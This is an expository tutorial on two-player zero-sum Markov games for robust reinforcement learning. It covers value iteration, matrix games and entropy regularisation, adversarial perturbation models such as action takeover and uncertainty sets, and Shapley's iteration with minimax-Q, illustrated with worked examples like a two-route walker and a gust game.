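# Two-player zero-sum Markov games as a model of adversarial environment perturbation in reinforcement learning

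## Decision processes, matrix games and entropy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Much of this learning happens in a simulator, where a robot can fall without damage, but conditions outside the simulator may differ. A walking controller trained on a simulated body of ten kilograms may have to move a real one of twelve, and a drone trained in still air may meet a gust of wind. A rule that was close to perfect in the simulator can then be poor or useless. One way to prepare the program, called the learner, for such differences is to train it against a second player, called the adversary. The learner collects the reward, while the adversary pushes the robot, alters its mass or interferes with its movements to make that reward as small as possible. The mathematical model of this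 contest is the two-player zero-sum Markov game.

A two-player zero-sum Markov game combines the Markov decision process, a theory of acting over time, with the matrix game, a theory of conflict in a single move. Entropy, a measure of randomness, is used in computing a solution.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models one decision-maker in an environment with no adversary. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

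*Value Iteration* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a service desk with a queue of at most twenty customers. The state is the number of customers waiting, and the desk can work fast or slowly. In each time step, a new customer arrives with probability 0.5, and the desk finishes serving the current customer with probability 0.7 in fast mode and 0.4 in slow mode. The reward for each step is reduced by 30 if the desk works fast, by 1 for each waiting customer, and by 500 if a customer finds the queue full and leaves. With γ = 0.99, the best rule is to work slowly while twelve or fewer customers wait and fast when there are more. This rule was calculated for an arrival probability of 0.5, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that it is still good if customers arrive more often.

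A policy is a rule of this kind: for each state it gives a probability π(a | s) to each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The discounted return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

of the rewards along the way, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), however long the process runs. Agarwal and colleagues give the case of a walker who earns 1 on reaching a goal and 0 before that: a goal d steps away is worth γ^d, or 0.729 for three steps at γ = 0.9.

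The value function of a policy assigns to each state the return that the policy earns on average from there. Since different policies might be best from different starting points, it is not obvious that "the best policy" means anything. It does. Agarwal and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other from all starting states at once, even when the competition includes policies that remember the whole history or toss coins. Its value function V satisfies the Bellman equation:

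V(s) = max_a ( r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the action value, Q(s, a). An agent that knows Q can act optimally by picking the action with the largest Q in each state.

### Value iteration and contractions

The unknown V appears on both sides of the Bellman equation. Value iteration handles this by starting with any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the result as the new guess. If T denotes one such sweep, the Bellman equation becomes V = TV.

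The procedure works because T is a contraction: it brings any two guesses closer together. Measure the distance between guesses V and W by the largest gap between them at any state, ‖V − W‖. Van Roy needs only a few lines for the proof. Suppose TV is larger than TW at some state, and take the action that achieves the maximum for V. The same action was available under W, so the gap between TV and TW at that state is no larger than the gap for this one action. There the immediate reward cancels. What remains is γ times an average of V − W over the possible next states, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Exchanging V and W covers the other direction, so

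‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

V = TV therefore has at most one solution, because if there were two, a sweep would leave both unchanged and yet shrink the distance between them. Banach's fixed-point theorem also implies that a solution exists and that repeated sweeps converge to it from any starting guess. After k sweeps, the error is at most γ^k times the initial error.

With a single state, a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the true value is 10, and the successive guesses 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71 have errors of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. It takes 44 sweeps to reduce the error to below 1% of its initial value. With γ = 0.99, which gives more weight to distant rewards, it takes 459.

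The proof uses only one property of the maximum, which is that changing every entry by at most δ changes the maximum by at most δ. Some other functions that reduce a list or table to a single number also have this property, so they can replace the maximum in the proof.

### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

In a matrix game two players move once, at the same time. The learner chooses a row a, the adversary chooses a column b, and the learner receives the entry M(a, b) while the adversary receives −M(a, b). The two payoffs add up to zero, hence "zero-sum". In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin, and the learner wins if the sides match:

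| | Adversary shows heads | Adversary shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Learner shows tails | −1 | 1 |

A pure strategy is a single action. In matching pennies, if the learner must commit to one and the adversary knows which, the learner gets −1 every time. If the adversary must commit first instead, the learner gets 1.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If the learner shows heads with probability x, its average payoff is 2x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. One of these is negative unless x = 1/2, where both are 0. So a learner who shows heads with probability 1/2 averages 0 whatever the adversary does, even if the adversary knows this probability. By the same reasoning, the adversary can hold the learner's average to 0, so going second is no longer an advantage.

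John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is no peculiarity of pennies. His minimax theorem covers every matrix game with finitely many actions:

max_x min_y Σ_a,b x(a) M(a, b) y(b) = min_y max_x Σ_a,b x(a) M(a, b) y(b)

Here x and y range over the mixed strategies of the learner and the adversary. The left side is the highest expected payoff the learner can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest to which the adversary can limit the learner. The two sides are equal, and this common payoff is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves both guarantees is an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

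The equilibrium need not give heads and tails equal probability. Suppose a match on heads pays the learner 3 instead of 1. If the learner shows heads with probability x, its expected payoff is 4x − 1 against heads and 1 − 2x against tails. The learner maximizes the smaller payoff by making the two equal, which gives x = 1/3 and a value of 1/3. The learner therefore shows heads less often than before, even though matching on heads now pays more. If it showed heads more often than this, the adversary could lower its expected payoff by showing tails.

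For larger tables, the same idea becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Solving it gives the largest number v for which some mixed strategy earns at least v against every column.

### From one move to many

Games that combine matrix games with changing states are older than reinforcement learning. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) defined games in which the players' joint choices also determine the next state. Shapley proved that these games have an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state, as Solan and Vieille recount in *Stochastic games* (2015). Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought these games to machine learning. Control engineers reached a similar idea separately through worst-case control, in which an engineer designs a controller for the most harmful disturbance of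 limited size and so in effect plays a game against the disturbance.

Markov games predate Markov decision processes. A proof that value iteration converges in the games dates from 1953, and the decision processes date from 1957. Littman, who first thought of his games as a generalisation of decision processes, describes learning this history in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*. A decision process is a Markov game in which the adversary has one action in every state, and a matrix game is a Markov game with a single state.

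When the adversary has a real choice, a deterministic policy may no longer be good enough. Littman showed how much this can matter with a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Two players move at the same time, in one of four directions or not at all. A defender who stands where the attacker wants to go takes the ball, so any predictable attack has a perfect defence.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, a trial-and-error relative of value iteration that keeps the ordinary maximum and so produces a deterministic policy. The other two used his minimax-Q, which replaces the maximum with the value of a matrix game. For each method, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same design. All four then won more than 99 per cent of their completed games against the random opponent. Next, Littman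 froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent.

A true minimax policy would break even in a fair game, so minimax-Q had not finished learning. Littman's description of the better policy as "beatable but only barely so" is slightly generous for a win rate of 37.5 per cent, though that is still far above the other policy's zero. The result comes from one small game, but it is a reason to be wary of judging a policy by its score against the opponents or environmental conditions it met in training.

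### Entropy, softmax and log-sum-exp

In a game, the action that maximizes a player's payoff can change abruptly when the opponent's strategy changes only slightly. In matching pennies, a learner who wins by matching the adversary does best to play tails if the adversary shows heads 49 per cent of the time, and heads if the adversary shows heads 51 per cent of the time. An algorithm that always moves to the best reply can therefore cycle between actions. Adding a small reward for randomness, usually measured by entropy, makes the learner's reply change smoothly.

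The Shannon entropy of a policy π over n actions is

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a),

with natural logarithms throughout. It is 0 when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n are equally likely. A fair coin has entropy 0.693, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325. Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares π with a reference distribution ρ:

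KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The relative entropy of π with respect to ρ is 0 when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If ρ is uniform over n actions, it equals log n − H(π), so penalizing relative entropy and rewarding entropy both move the policy toward the uniform distribution.

Now let action a have payoff q(a), and let a player maximise the expected payoff plus τ times the entropy, where the positive number τ is the temperature. Define Z = Σ_a exp(q(a)/τ), and let σ be the softmax distribution, σ(a) = exp(q(a)/τ)/Z. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every policy π,

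Σ_a π(a) q(a) + τ H(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ σ).

Only the last term depends on π, and it lowers the score least when π = σ. So the best policy is the softmax σ, and the maximum score is τ log Z = τ log Σ_a exp(q(a)/τ), which is called the log-sum-exp.

For two actions with payoffs 1 and 0 and a temperature of 0.5, the softmax gives the better action a probability of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. The expected payoff is also 0.881, the entropy is 0.365, and the score is 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.365 = 1.063, which equals 0.5 log(e² + 1). At a temperature of 0.1, the better action has a probability of 0.99995 and the score is 1 to four decimal places. At a temperature of 2, the probability and the expected payoff fall to 0.622, while the score rises to 1.948, nearly twice the highest payoff. Most of that score is the entropy bonus, so a log-sum-exp value greatly overstates the expected payoff at high temperatures.

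The discrepancy has a limit. Putting all the probability on the best action scores max q with no bonus, and no bonus can exceed τ log n, so

max_a q(a) ≤ τ log Σ_a exp(q(a)/τ) ≤ max_a q(a) + τ log n.

The softmax player's ordinary payoff is likewise at most τ log n below the maximum. In the example with τ = 0.5, it is 0.119 below the maximum, and the bound is 0.347. Both gaps shrink to 0 as τ goes to 0.

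Published formulas often look different from these. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) subtracts 1/β times the relative entropy to a reference policy, so its β is 1/τ. The best policy then multiplies each softmax weight by the reference probability of the action. A large β gives ordinary maximisation, while a β near 0 keeps the player close to the reference policy, which suited the paper's aim of building video-game opponents that people can sometimes beat. With a uniform reference, the policy is exactly the softmax above, but each step's score is lower by τ log n, where n is the number of actions. Over an endless discounted process with n actions in every state, the difference adds up to τ log n/(1 − γ), or 3.47 for two actions at τ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Two papers can therefore report quite different values for the same behaviour.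 Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with the log-sum-exp turns value iteration into soft value iteration, which Grau-Moya and colleagues extended from one player to two.

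## How a learner and an adversary share one decision process

The two players in Littman's soccer game have the same moves. When the second player instead represents a change in the environment, the mathematics stays the same, but most of the modelling work goes into deciding what this adversary may do.

### The game

A two-player zero-sum Markov game has these parts:

- a set of states s, common to both players;
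- a set A of actions a for the learner and a set B of actions b for the adversary;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of reaching s′ from s when the learner chooses a and the adversary chooses b;
- a reward r(s, a, b), which the learner receives while the adversary receives −r(s, a, b);
- a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states, as in a Markov decision process.

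The learner has a policy π(a | s) and the adversary has a policy ν(b | s). From a starting state s₀ = s, the two policies together give the learner the average return

V(s; π, ν) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, b₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁, b₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, b₂) + … ],

where E denotes the average over all the random choices. Wind gains nothing when a drone crashes, of course, so the payoff −r makes no claim about anybody's motives. It is a way of directing the search towards the disturbances that hurt the learner most.

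*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses this game to train simulated robots. At each time step, both players observe the current state and each chooses an action without seeing the other's choice. The environment then produces the next state and the two payoffs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same timing and explicitly sets aside turn-based games, in which one player moves after the other. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also has both players move at once, but writes the game with a cost that the learner minimises.

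An adversary that knows the learner's policy may still be unable to predict the next action if the policy is randomized, as when a player in matching pennies chooses heads or tails with equal probability. If the policy is deterministic, anyone who knows it and sees the state can predict the action.

If one player's policy stays fixed, the other player faces an ordinary decision process. For a fixed ν, the learner's transition function and reward are the averages

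P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) and r_ν(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) r(s, a, b),

and value iteration finds the best reply. The same holds for the adversary when π is fixed. What makes the game harder than a decision process is that each player's best policy depends on the other's.

### The two-route problem

A small example shows what an adversary can do. A walker starts at S and can take a short route over a ledge L or a long route along a path P. (This P is a place, while the transition function always comes with its arguments.)

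| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S | short | go to L |
| S | long | go to P |
| L | ahead | end with 10 |
| L | aside | end with −10 |
| P | ahead | end with 8 |
| P | aside | stay at P |

There are no other rewards, and γ = 0.9. The final payoff is attached to the end state, which the walker reaches one step after choosing the action, so it is multiplied by γ once. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also attaches rewards to states rather than actions.

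With no adversary, going ahead at L is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going ahead at P is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and waiting there for one step first would reduce this to 6.48. At S, the short route is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the long route 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48. So V(L) = 9, V(P) = 7.2 and V(S) = 8.1, and the best policy takes the short route by the ledge.

Now suppose that at every step, with probability p, an adversary picks the action from the two available to the learner in that state. One wrong action at L turns a payoff of 10 into −10, while a wrong action at P wastes only a step. The unperturbed values don't reflect this difference, because the best policy never takes the wrong action in either state. Whether the ledge remains the better route depends on p, and we need the min-max value of the game to determine this.

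### Four ways to turn a perturbation into an action

Let P₀(s′ | s, a) and r₀(s, a) denote the transition and reward functions of the environment without an adversary. A construction has to specify what b is and how it changes these two functions.

**External forces.** Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push the robot. Its action b is a force, and P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the simulator moves from s to s′ when the motors apply a and the outside force b acts on the body. With no force, the original environment returns: P(s′ | s, a, 0) = P₀(s′ | s, a). For a body of mass m that slides along a line without friction, the new velocity after a short time Δ is

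v′ = v + (a + b)Δ/m.

This formula also shows how a force can stand for an error in the simulator. Suppose the learner pushes with 60 newtons. A simulated body of 10 kilograms accelerates at 6 metres per second squared, while a real one of 12 kilograms accelerates at 5. An adversary that pushes back on the lighter body with 10 newtons reduces its acceleration to 5 as well. In general, if the learner pushes with force a, the adversary needs the force −a/6, so it has to predict what the learner will do.

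The two players can have different abilities. In one of Pinto and colleagues' tasks, the learner balances a pole by pushing a cart along a line, while the adversary pushes on the pole in two dimensions. In another, the learner controls the three joints of a one-legged hopping robot and the adversary pushes on its foot. The designer limits the adversary by choosing where its forces act and how large they can be. Pinto and colleagues suggest that an adversary could also have powers that no player inside the simulated world would have, such as suddenly changing the friction or the mass.

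The limit on force matters because a strong enough adversary can make any task impossible, leaving the learner nothing to learn from. Lee and Lee point out that an unrestrained adversary can raise the learner's cost simply by pushing harder. Instead of fixing a limit, they divide the total discounted cost by the total discounted square of the force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it benefits the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The payoff is then a quotient of two discounted sums, which falls slightly outside the definition above. Their earlier method stayed closer to that definition by including in each step's reward a penalty for large disturbances. Such a penalty is one reason to let r depend on b.

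**Takeover.** An adversary can also act through the learner's own controls. In Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, both players choose from the same action set, and the environment executes the adversary's choice with probability p and the learner's otherwise:

P(s′ | s, a, b) = (1 − p) P₀(s′ | s, a) + p P₀(s′ | s, b)

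r(s, a, b) = (1 − p) r₀(s, a) + p r₀(s, b)

This is called a probabilistic action robust Markov decision process, or PR-MDP. The two-route problem with an adversary is a PR-MDP. At L, if the learner chooses "ahead" and the adversary chooses "aside", the walk ends with 10 with probability 1 − p and with −10 with probability p.

The action set and p, the probability that the adversary acts at any given step, limit what the adversary can do. It can take only the actions available to the learner in the same state. It also cannot choose to act when it would do the most damage, because an independent random draw at each step decides whose action is used. At p = 0.1, the adversary gets no turn in about 35 per cent of ten-step runs. Tessler and colleagues compare a takeover to an abrupt interruption, such as somebody pushing the robot.

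Viano and colleagues use the same transition formula, but their α is the learner's share of control, whereas in Tessler and colleagues α is the adversary's. An α of 0.9 therefore gives the adversary 10% of the control in Viano and colleagues and 90% in Tessler and colleagues.

**Blending.** Where actions are numbers, such as the torque of a motor, the environment can mix the two choices instead of picking one. Tessler and colleagues call this a noisy action robust Markov decision process, or NR-MDP. In the notation of Kamalaruban and colleagues, the executed action is (1 − δ)a + δb, so

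P(s′ | s, a, b) = P₀(s′ | s, (1 − δ)a + δb)

r(s, a, b) = r₀(s, (1 − δ)a + δb)

with δ between 0 and 1. The weight δ limits the adversary, as does the range of allowed actions. The action set must also contain every mixture of its members. An interval of torques does, but a list such as "short" and "long" does not, so the two-route problem has a takeover version and no blended one.

Suppose torques run from −1 to 1, the learner chooses 1 and the adversary chooses −1. With blending at δ = 0.1, the motor applies 0.8 at every step. With takeover at p = 0.1, it applies 1 on about nine steps out of ten and −1 on the rest. The average torque is 0.8 in both cases, but a robot that can cope with a slightly weak motor may still fall over when the motor briefly runs backwards. Tessler and colleagues therefore associate blending with a constant interfering force, or with a robot that is heavier or lighter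 than expected.

With blending, an adversary that chooses zero torque still perturbs the environment, because the motor applies only 0.9 times the torque the learner chose. To leave the environment unchanged, the adversary has to choose the same action as the learner. An adversary that applies external forces can do so by choosing zero force.

In a blended game, the damage done by the adversary's action b can depend heavily on the learner's action a. Tessler and colleagues analyse an example in which the reward is the square of the executed action and actions range from −1 to 1. Suppose δ = 0.25 and the adversary chooses −1. If the learner also chooses −1, the reward is 1. If the learner chooses 1, the executed action is 0.5 and the reward falls to 0.25. With takeover at p = 0.25, the expected reward is 0.75a² + 0.25b², which equals 1 in both cases, and the adversary's contribution of 0.25b²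 does not depend on a.

**Direct choice of the next state's distribution.** In the most general of the four constructions, the adversary chooses the next state's distribution directly instead of applying forces or controls. After seeing the state s and the learner's action a, it picks a probability distribution q over next states, and the environment draws s′ from q. The only limit is that q must belong to an uncertainty set U(s, a), which contains the distributions allowed in state s after action a. This is the game behind the robust Markov decision process, which Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a set of benchmark tasks for robust reinforcement learning, trace to work from 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

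Here the adversary knows more than in the game defined above, because it sees a before it moves. A change of bookkeeping brings the two into line. Let the adversary's action b be a complete plan, with one distribution b_a from U(s, a) for each action a that the learner might take. The adversary can commit to this plan at the same time as the learner chooses, and the transition function becomes

P(s′ | s, a, b) = b_a(s′).

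The reward can stay at r₀(s, a). An adversary that plans a response to every possible action in advance can achieve the same result as one that waits to see which action the learner takes.

In the two-route problem, a takeover at S can only lead to L or P, because every action at S leads to one of them. An adversary that chose the next state directly could send the walker from S straight to the end worth −10, if the uncertainty set allowed it. That may be far too pessimistic, so it matters a great deal how the designer defines the set. In the software of Zouitine and colleagues, the designer defines it with ranges of physical quantities. For example, the adversary picks the mass of a humanoid robot's torso from a range of 0.1 to 16, and the simulator computes the next state.

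Zouitine and colleagues also distinguish a static adversary, which picks one transition function for the whole run, from a dynamic one, which picks again at every step. A robot whose mass is unknown but constant corresponds to a static adversary. The game above is dynamic, so its adversary could make the robot heavy while it climbs and light while it brakes.

### Noise, randomised simulators and false readings

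Engineers perturbed their simulators long before anyone trained an adversary to do it. Much of this practice involves a different mathematical problem from the two-player zero-sum Markov game, although the two look similar.

Tessler and colleagues tested their trained robots by replacing the chosen action, with some fixed probability, with a randomly sampled one. This random noise is equivalent to a takeover by a player with a fixed policy, and averaging over that policy leaves an ordinary decision process. At the ledge, with p = 0.2, a random takeover chooses "aside" half the time, so a learner who always goes ahead falls with probability 0.1. An adversary trying to cause a fall would double that to 0.2. The noise also stays the same if the learner changes its policy to avoid one danger, while an adversary can look for the next weak point.

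Pinto and colleagues also advise against using a fixed disturbance, even a deliberately harmful one, because the learner could adapt to that disturbance and little else. For example, a robot that is always pushed from the left can learn to lean left, which doesn't help when the push comes from the right. They therefore train the adversary alongside the learner.

Domain randomisation varies the environment itself. The designer chooses a distribution D over transition functions, for instance by choosing ranges for mass and friction, and the learner maximises its average return over draws from D. The two objectives are

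max_π E_{P∼D} V(s; π, P) for randomisation and

max_π min_ν V(s; π, ν) for the game,

where V(s; π, P) is the return of π under the transition function P.

Suppose there are ten equally likely environments. One policy earns 10 in nine of them and −50 in the tenth, while another earns 3 in all ten. The first policy averages 4 and the second averages 3, so the first is better if the environment is chosen at random. An adversary would choose the tenth environment, which makes the second policy better. Neither criterion is right in general. If the tenth environment never occurs outside the simulator, the second policy earns 7 points less every time with no benefit.

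Pinto and colleagues start from a criterion between the two, conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst given share of cases. Over the worst half of the ten environments, the risky policy averages −2 and the steady one still earns 3. They replace the share with the adversary's maximum force and argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller, worse share. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but they give no formula for converting force into a share.

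Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that randomisation has worked convincingly in applications, even though it does not optimise the worst case. Unlike adversarial training, it also doesn't require training a second player. However, Lee and Lee note that its results depend on the ranges the designer picks. An adversary poses much the same difficulty, since the designer must choose its force limit or uncertainty set.

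An attack on the learner's observations departs further from the game. The service desk from earlier should work slowly with up to twelve customers waiting and fast with more. An attacker who tampers with the counter can make it show five customers when eighteen are waiting, so the desk will work slowly. The attack doesn't affect the customers or the desk's machinery, so P₀ is unchanged. But the learner now chooses action a based on a false state ŝ, with probability π(a | ŝ), while what happens next still depends on the true state s.

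This breaks the condition that both players observe the state. Zouitine and colleagues classify such attacks separately because they lead to a partially observable decision process, in which the decision-maker receives only incomplete or unreliable information about the state. The learner may then need a memory. If the counter showed seventeen customers a moment ago, a reading of five is suspicious, but a policy that uses only the latest reading cannot take this into account. The attacker does not need a memory against a fixed π, because it still faces an ordinary decision process, with the false reading ŝ as its action and transition probabilities Σ_a π(a | ŝ) P₀(s′ | s, a).

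The literature does not always make this distinction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes sensor noise, along with model errors and disturbances from the environment, among the external disturbances that a zero-sum Markov game can represent. A false reading that leads the desk to choose slow mode does have the same immediate effect as a takeover that forces it into slow mode. In the game, though, the learner sees the true length of the queue at the next step and can switch to fast mode. A policy that relies on this correction may do badly when the counter keeps showing five.

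## The min-max value and the order of moves

The walker in the two-route problem must choose between a short route over a ledge and a long, safe one, and the better choice depends on how often the adversary takes over. Finding the frequency at which the better choice changes requires an exact definition of "the best the learner can do against an adversary". Even in a game with a single move, three different numbers could fit that description.

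### The gust game

A drone has to cross a gap between two buildings. It can fly low or high, and the adversary can send a gust through the gap at either level. The low path is quicker, but a gust there does more damage. The learner's payoffs are:

| | Gust high | Gust low |
|---|---|---|
| Fly low | 3 | 0 |
| Fly high | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the adversary sees whether the drone flies low or high before it sends the gust. Flying low then earns the learner 0 and flying high earns 1, so the learner flies high and gets 1. If the adversary has to commit first, the learner can respond to a high gust by flying low, which earns 3, and to a low gust by flying high, which earns 2. The adversary therefore sends the low gust, and the learner gets 2.

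If both players move at once, the learner can gain by randomising. When it flies low with probability x, it averages 1 + 2x against a high gust and 2 − 2x against a low one. Both averages equal 1.5 at x = 1/4. The adversary can keep the learner's average from exceeding 1.5 by choosing each gust with probability 1/2. The value of the game is therefore 1.5, halfway between the results for the two orders of play.

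An adversary that knows only the probabilities (1/4, 3/4) cannot push the average below 1.5, but one that sees the actual choice can lower it to 0.75 by replying with a low gust whenever the drone flies low and a high gust whenever it flies high. Against such an adversary, the learner should stop randomising and fly high every time.

### Max-min, min-max and the saddle point

In a Markov game, the players choose policies instead of single actions, and V(s; π, ν) is the learner's average return from state s. The worst-case return of a policy π is min_ν V(s; π, ν), the return against the adversary's best reply. Two quantities correspond to the two orders of commitment:

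max-min: max_π min_ν V(s; π, ν)

min-max: min_ν max_π V(s; π, ν)

In the max-min, the learner commits to a policy first and the adversary responds to it. The min-max reverses this order. Committing to a policy reveals less than committing to an action, because the policy may be random.

The max-min never exceeds the min-max. For any π and ν,

min_ν′ V(s; π, ν′) ≤ V(s; π, ν) ≤ max_π′ V(s; π′, ν).

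The left end of the inequality depends only on π and the right end only on ν. The inequality therefore still holds when π maximizes the left end and ν minimizes the right end, so the max-min is at most the min-max. This means that a player who moves second, after seeing the other's policy, does at least as well as when moving first.

When the two quantities are equal, their common value V\*(s) is the min-max value of the game. A pair of policies (π\*, ν\*) that achieves it from every state satisfies

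V(s; π, ν\*) ≤ V(s; π\*, ν\*) ≤ V(s; π\*, ν) for all π, ν and s.

The left inequality means that the learner gains nothing by changing its policy alone, and the right one means the same for the adversary. This equilibrium is also called a saddle point because the middle of a saddle is the lowest point from front to back and the highest from side to side.

A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, note that all of them have the same value. If the learner takes its policy from one equilibrium and the adversary takes its policy from another, the resulting pair is also an equilibrium, so the learner does not have to guess which equilibrium the adversary chose.

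### What the learner can count on

A learner that follows π\* earns on average at least V\*(s) from state s against every adversary in the model, even one that knows π\* and remembers the whole history of play. If the adversary plays badly, the learner may earn more. Littman calls such a policy "safe".

The exploitability of any other policy π is its shortfall, V\*(s) − min_ν V(s; π, ν). In the gust game, always flying high has a worst-case return of 1 and so an exploitability of 0.5, while always flying low has a worst-case return of 0 and an exploitability of 1.5. Computing the exploitability of a fixed policy in a Markov game requires solving the ordinary decision process that the adversary faces.

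Guan and colleagues use this idea to check whether a learning algorithm has found an equilibrium. They freeze the learner's policy and compute the adversary's best reply, then swap the roles and repeat. A state counts as solved only if the learned value and both best-reply values lie within a small relative error of the true value. This test is stricter than a win rate because a weakness counts even if no opponent in a tournament found it. However, their formula divides by the true value, so it is undefined in any state where the game is even and the value is 0.

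Against a weak adversary, the equilibrium policy earns less than it could. If the gust always comes high, a drone that flies low every time earns 3, while the equilibrium policy still averages 1.5. Littman's soccer players show a similar gap. Over 100,000 steps against the random opponent, the Q-learning policy trained against this opponent completed 11,300 games, and the minimax-Q policy with the same training completed 6,500. Both won nearly all their games, so the less cautious Q-learning policy scored far more often.

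Littman accepts, to some extent, the argument that a learner should simply adapt to whatever opponent it meets, but points out that a devious opponent can lead an adaptive learner into a poor policy and then exploit it.

The min-max value guarantees an average return over many runs, so the return in a single run can be lower. If both players of the gust game follow their equilibrium policies, the drone flies low into a low gust in one crossing out of eight and earns 0. The guarantee also holds only against adversaries that the model allows. If the model limits the adversary's push to 10 newtons, the value gives no lower bound on the return under a push of 11 newtons. The guarantee also doesn't cover an adversary with more information than the model allows. In the gust game, an adversary that sees the drone's choice before sending the gust cuts the equilibrium policy's average return to 0.75.

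### Shapley's iteration

The gust game has four entries, so it is easy to solve directly. A table of all policies in a Markov game would be too large to solve this way. With 20 states and two actions in each, the learner alone has over a million deterministic policies. Shapley's method instead solves one small matrix game per state.

Start with any guess V for the values of the states. In state s, the learner and the adversary then face a matrix game with the entries

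M(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

This is the stage game: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the two actions lead. A linear program finds its value. The unknowns are the learner's probabilities x(a) and a number v, and the task is to

maximise v subject to Σ_a x(a) M(a, b) ≥ v for every b, Σ_a x(a) = 1 and x(a) ≥ 0.

The constraints need to cover only the adversary's pure actions, because the learner's payoff against an adversary that randomizes is an average of its payoffs against those actions. In the gust game, if the learner flies low with probability x₁ and high with probability x₂, the constraints are 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ v and 2x₂ ≥ v. The solution is x = (1/4, 3/4) and v = 1.5.

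A sweep solves the stage game in every state and takes the results as the new guess. If T denotes one sweep, then

(TV)(s) = max_x min_b Σ_a x(a) M(a, b).

The proof that repeated sweeps converge follows the one for decision processes, but also uses the fact that changing every entry of a matrix game by at most δ changes its value by at most δ. To prove this, let N be a matrix whose entries differ from those of M by at most δ, and let the learner use in M the mixed strategy that is optimal in N. The learner gets at least the value of N minus δ, so the value of M is at least that. Exchanging M and N gives the other direction.

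Now take two guesses V and W. The rewards in their stage games are the same, and the entries differ by γ times an average of V − W over the next states, which is at most γ‖V − W‖. Hence

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

So T is a contraction, and the sweeps converge to a unique V\* with V\* = TV\*, whatever the starting guess.

It remains to show that V\*, the limit of the procedure, is the value of the whole game. Let the learner use, in each state, an optimal mixed strategy for the stage game built from V\*. Then, whatever the adversary does, the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times V\* at the next state is at least V\*(s). Applying this bound repeatedly shows that the discounted rewards of the first k steps plus γ^k times V\* at the state reached have an expected value of at least V\*(s). The last term vanishes as k grows, so the expected return is at least V\*(s). By the same argument,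 the adversary can keep the expected return from exceeding V\*(s). This proves Shapley's theorem that a discounted game with finitely many states and actions has a value and that each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

This argument depends on the discount factor. Littman notes that some games without discounting have no optimal strategies, because it is often best to put off a risky action forever.

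### Minimax-Q and the cost of linear programs

Shapley's iteration requires the full transition function. Minimax-Q is its counterpart for a learner that has only experience to go on. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a, b) of each stage-game entry. After seeing the actions a and b, the reward r and the next state s′, it updates the estimate by

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − λ) Q(s, a, b) + λ ( r + γ V(s′) ),

where λ is a learning rate. It then solves a linear program for the stage game in s to get a new V(s) and a new policy there. In Littman's soccer experiments, λ fell from 1 to 0.01 over the million training steps, and the learner took a random action one time in five so that it would keep exploring.

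Training each of Littman's minimax-Q policies took a million linear programs, one per update. The soccer game has only 760 states (380 placements of two players on twenty squares, times two possible owners of the ball). If the rules are known, value iteration with γ = 0.9 cuts the error below 1 per cent of its initial value in 44 sweeps, which take 33,440 linear programs. Learning from samples therefore took about 30 times as many. Minimax-Q also needs a larger table than ordinary Q-learning, because it stores 25 numbers per state, one for each pair of actions, instead of five.

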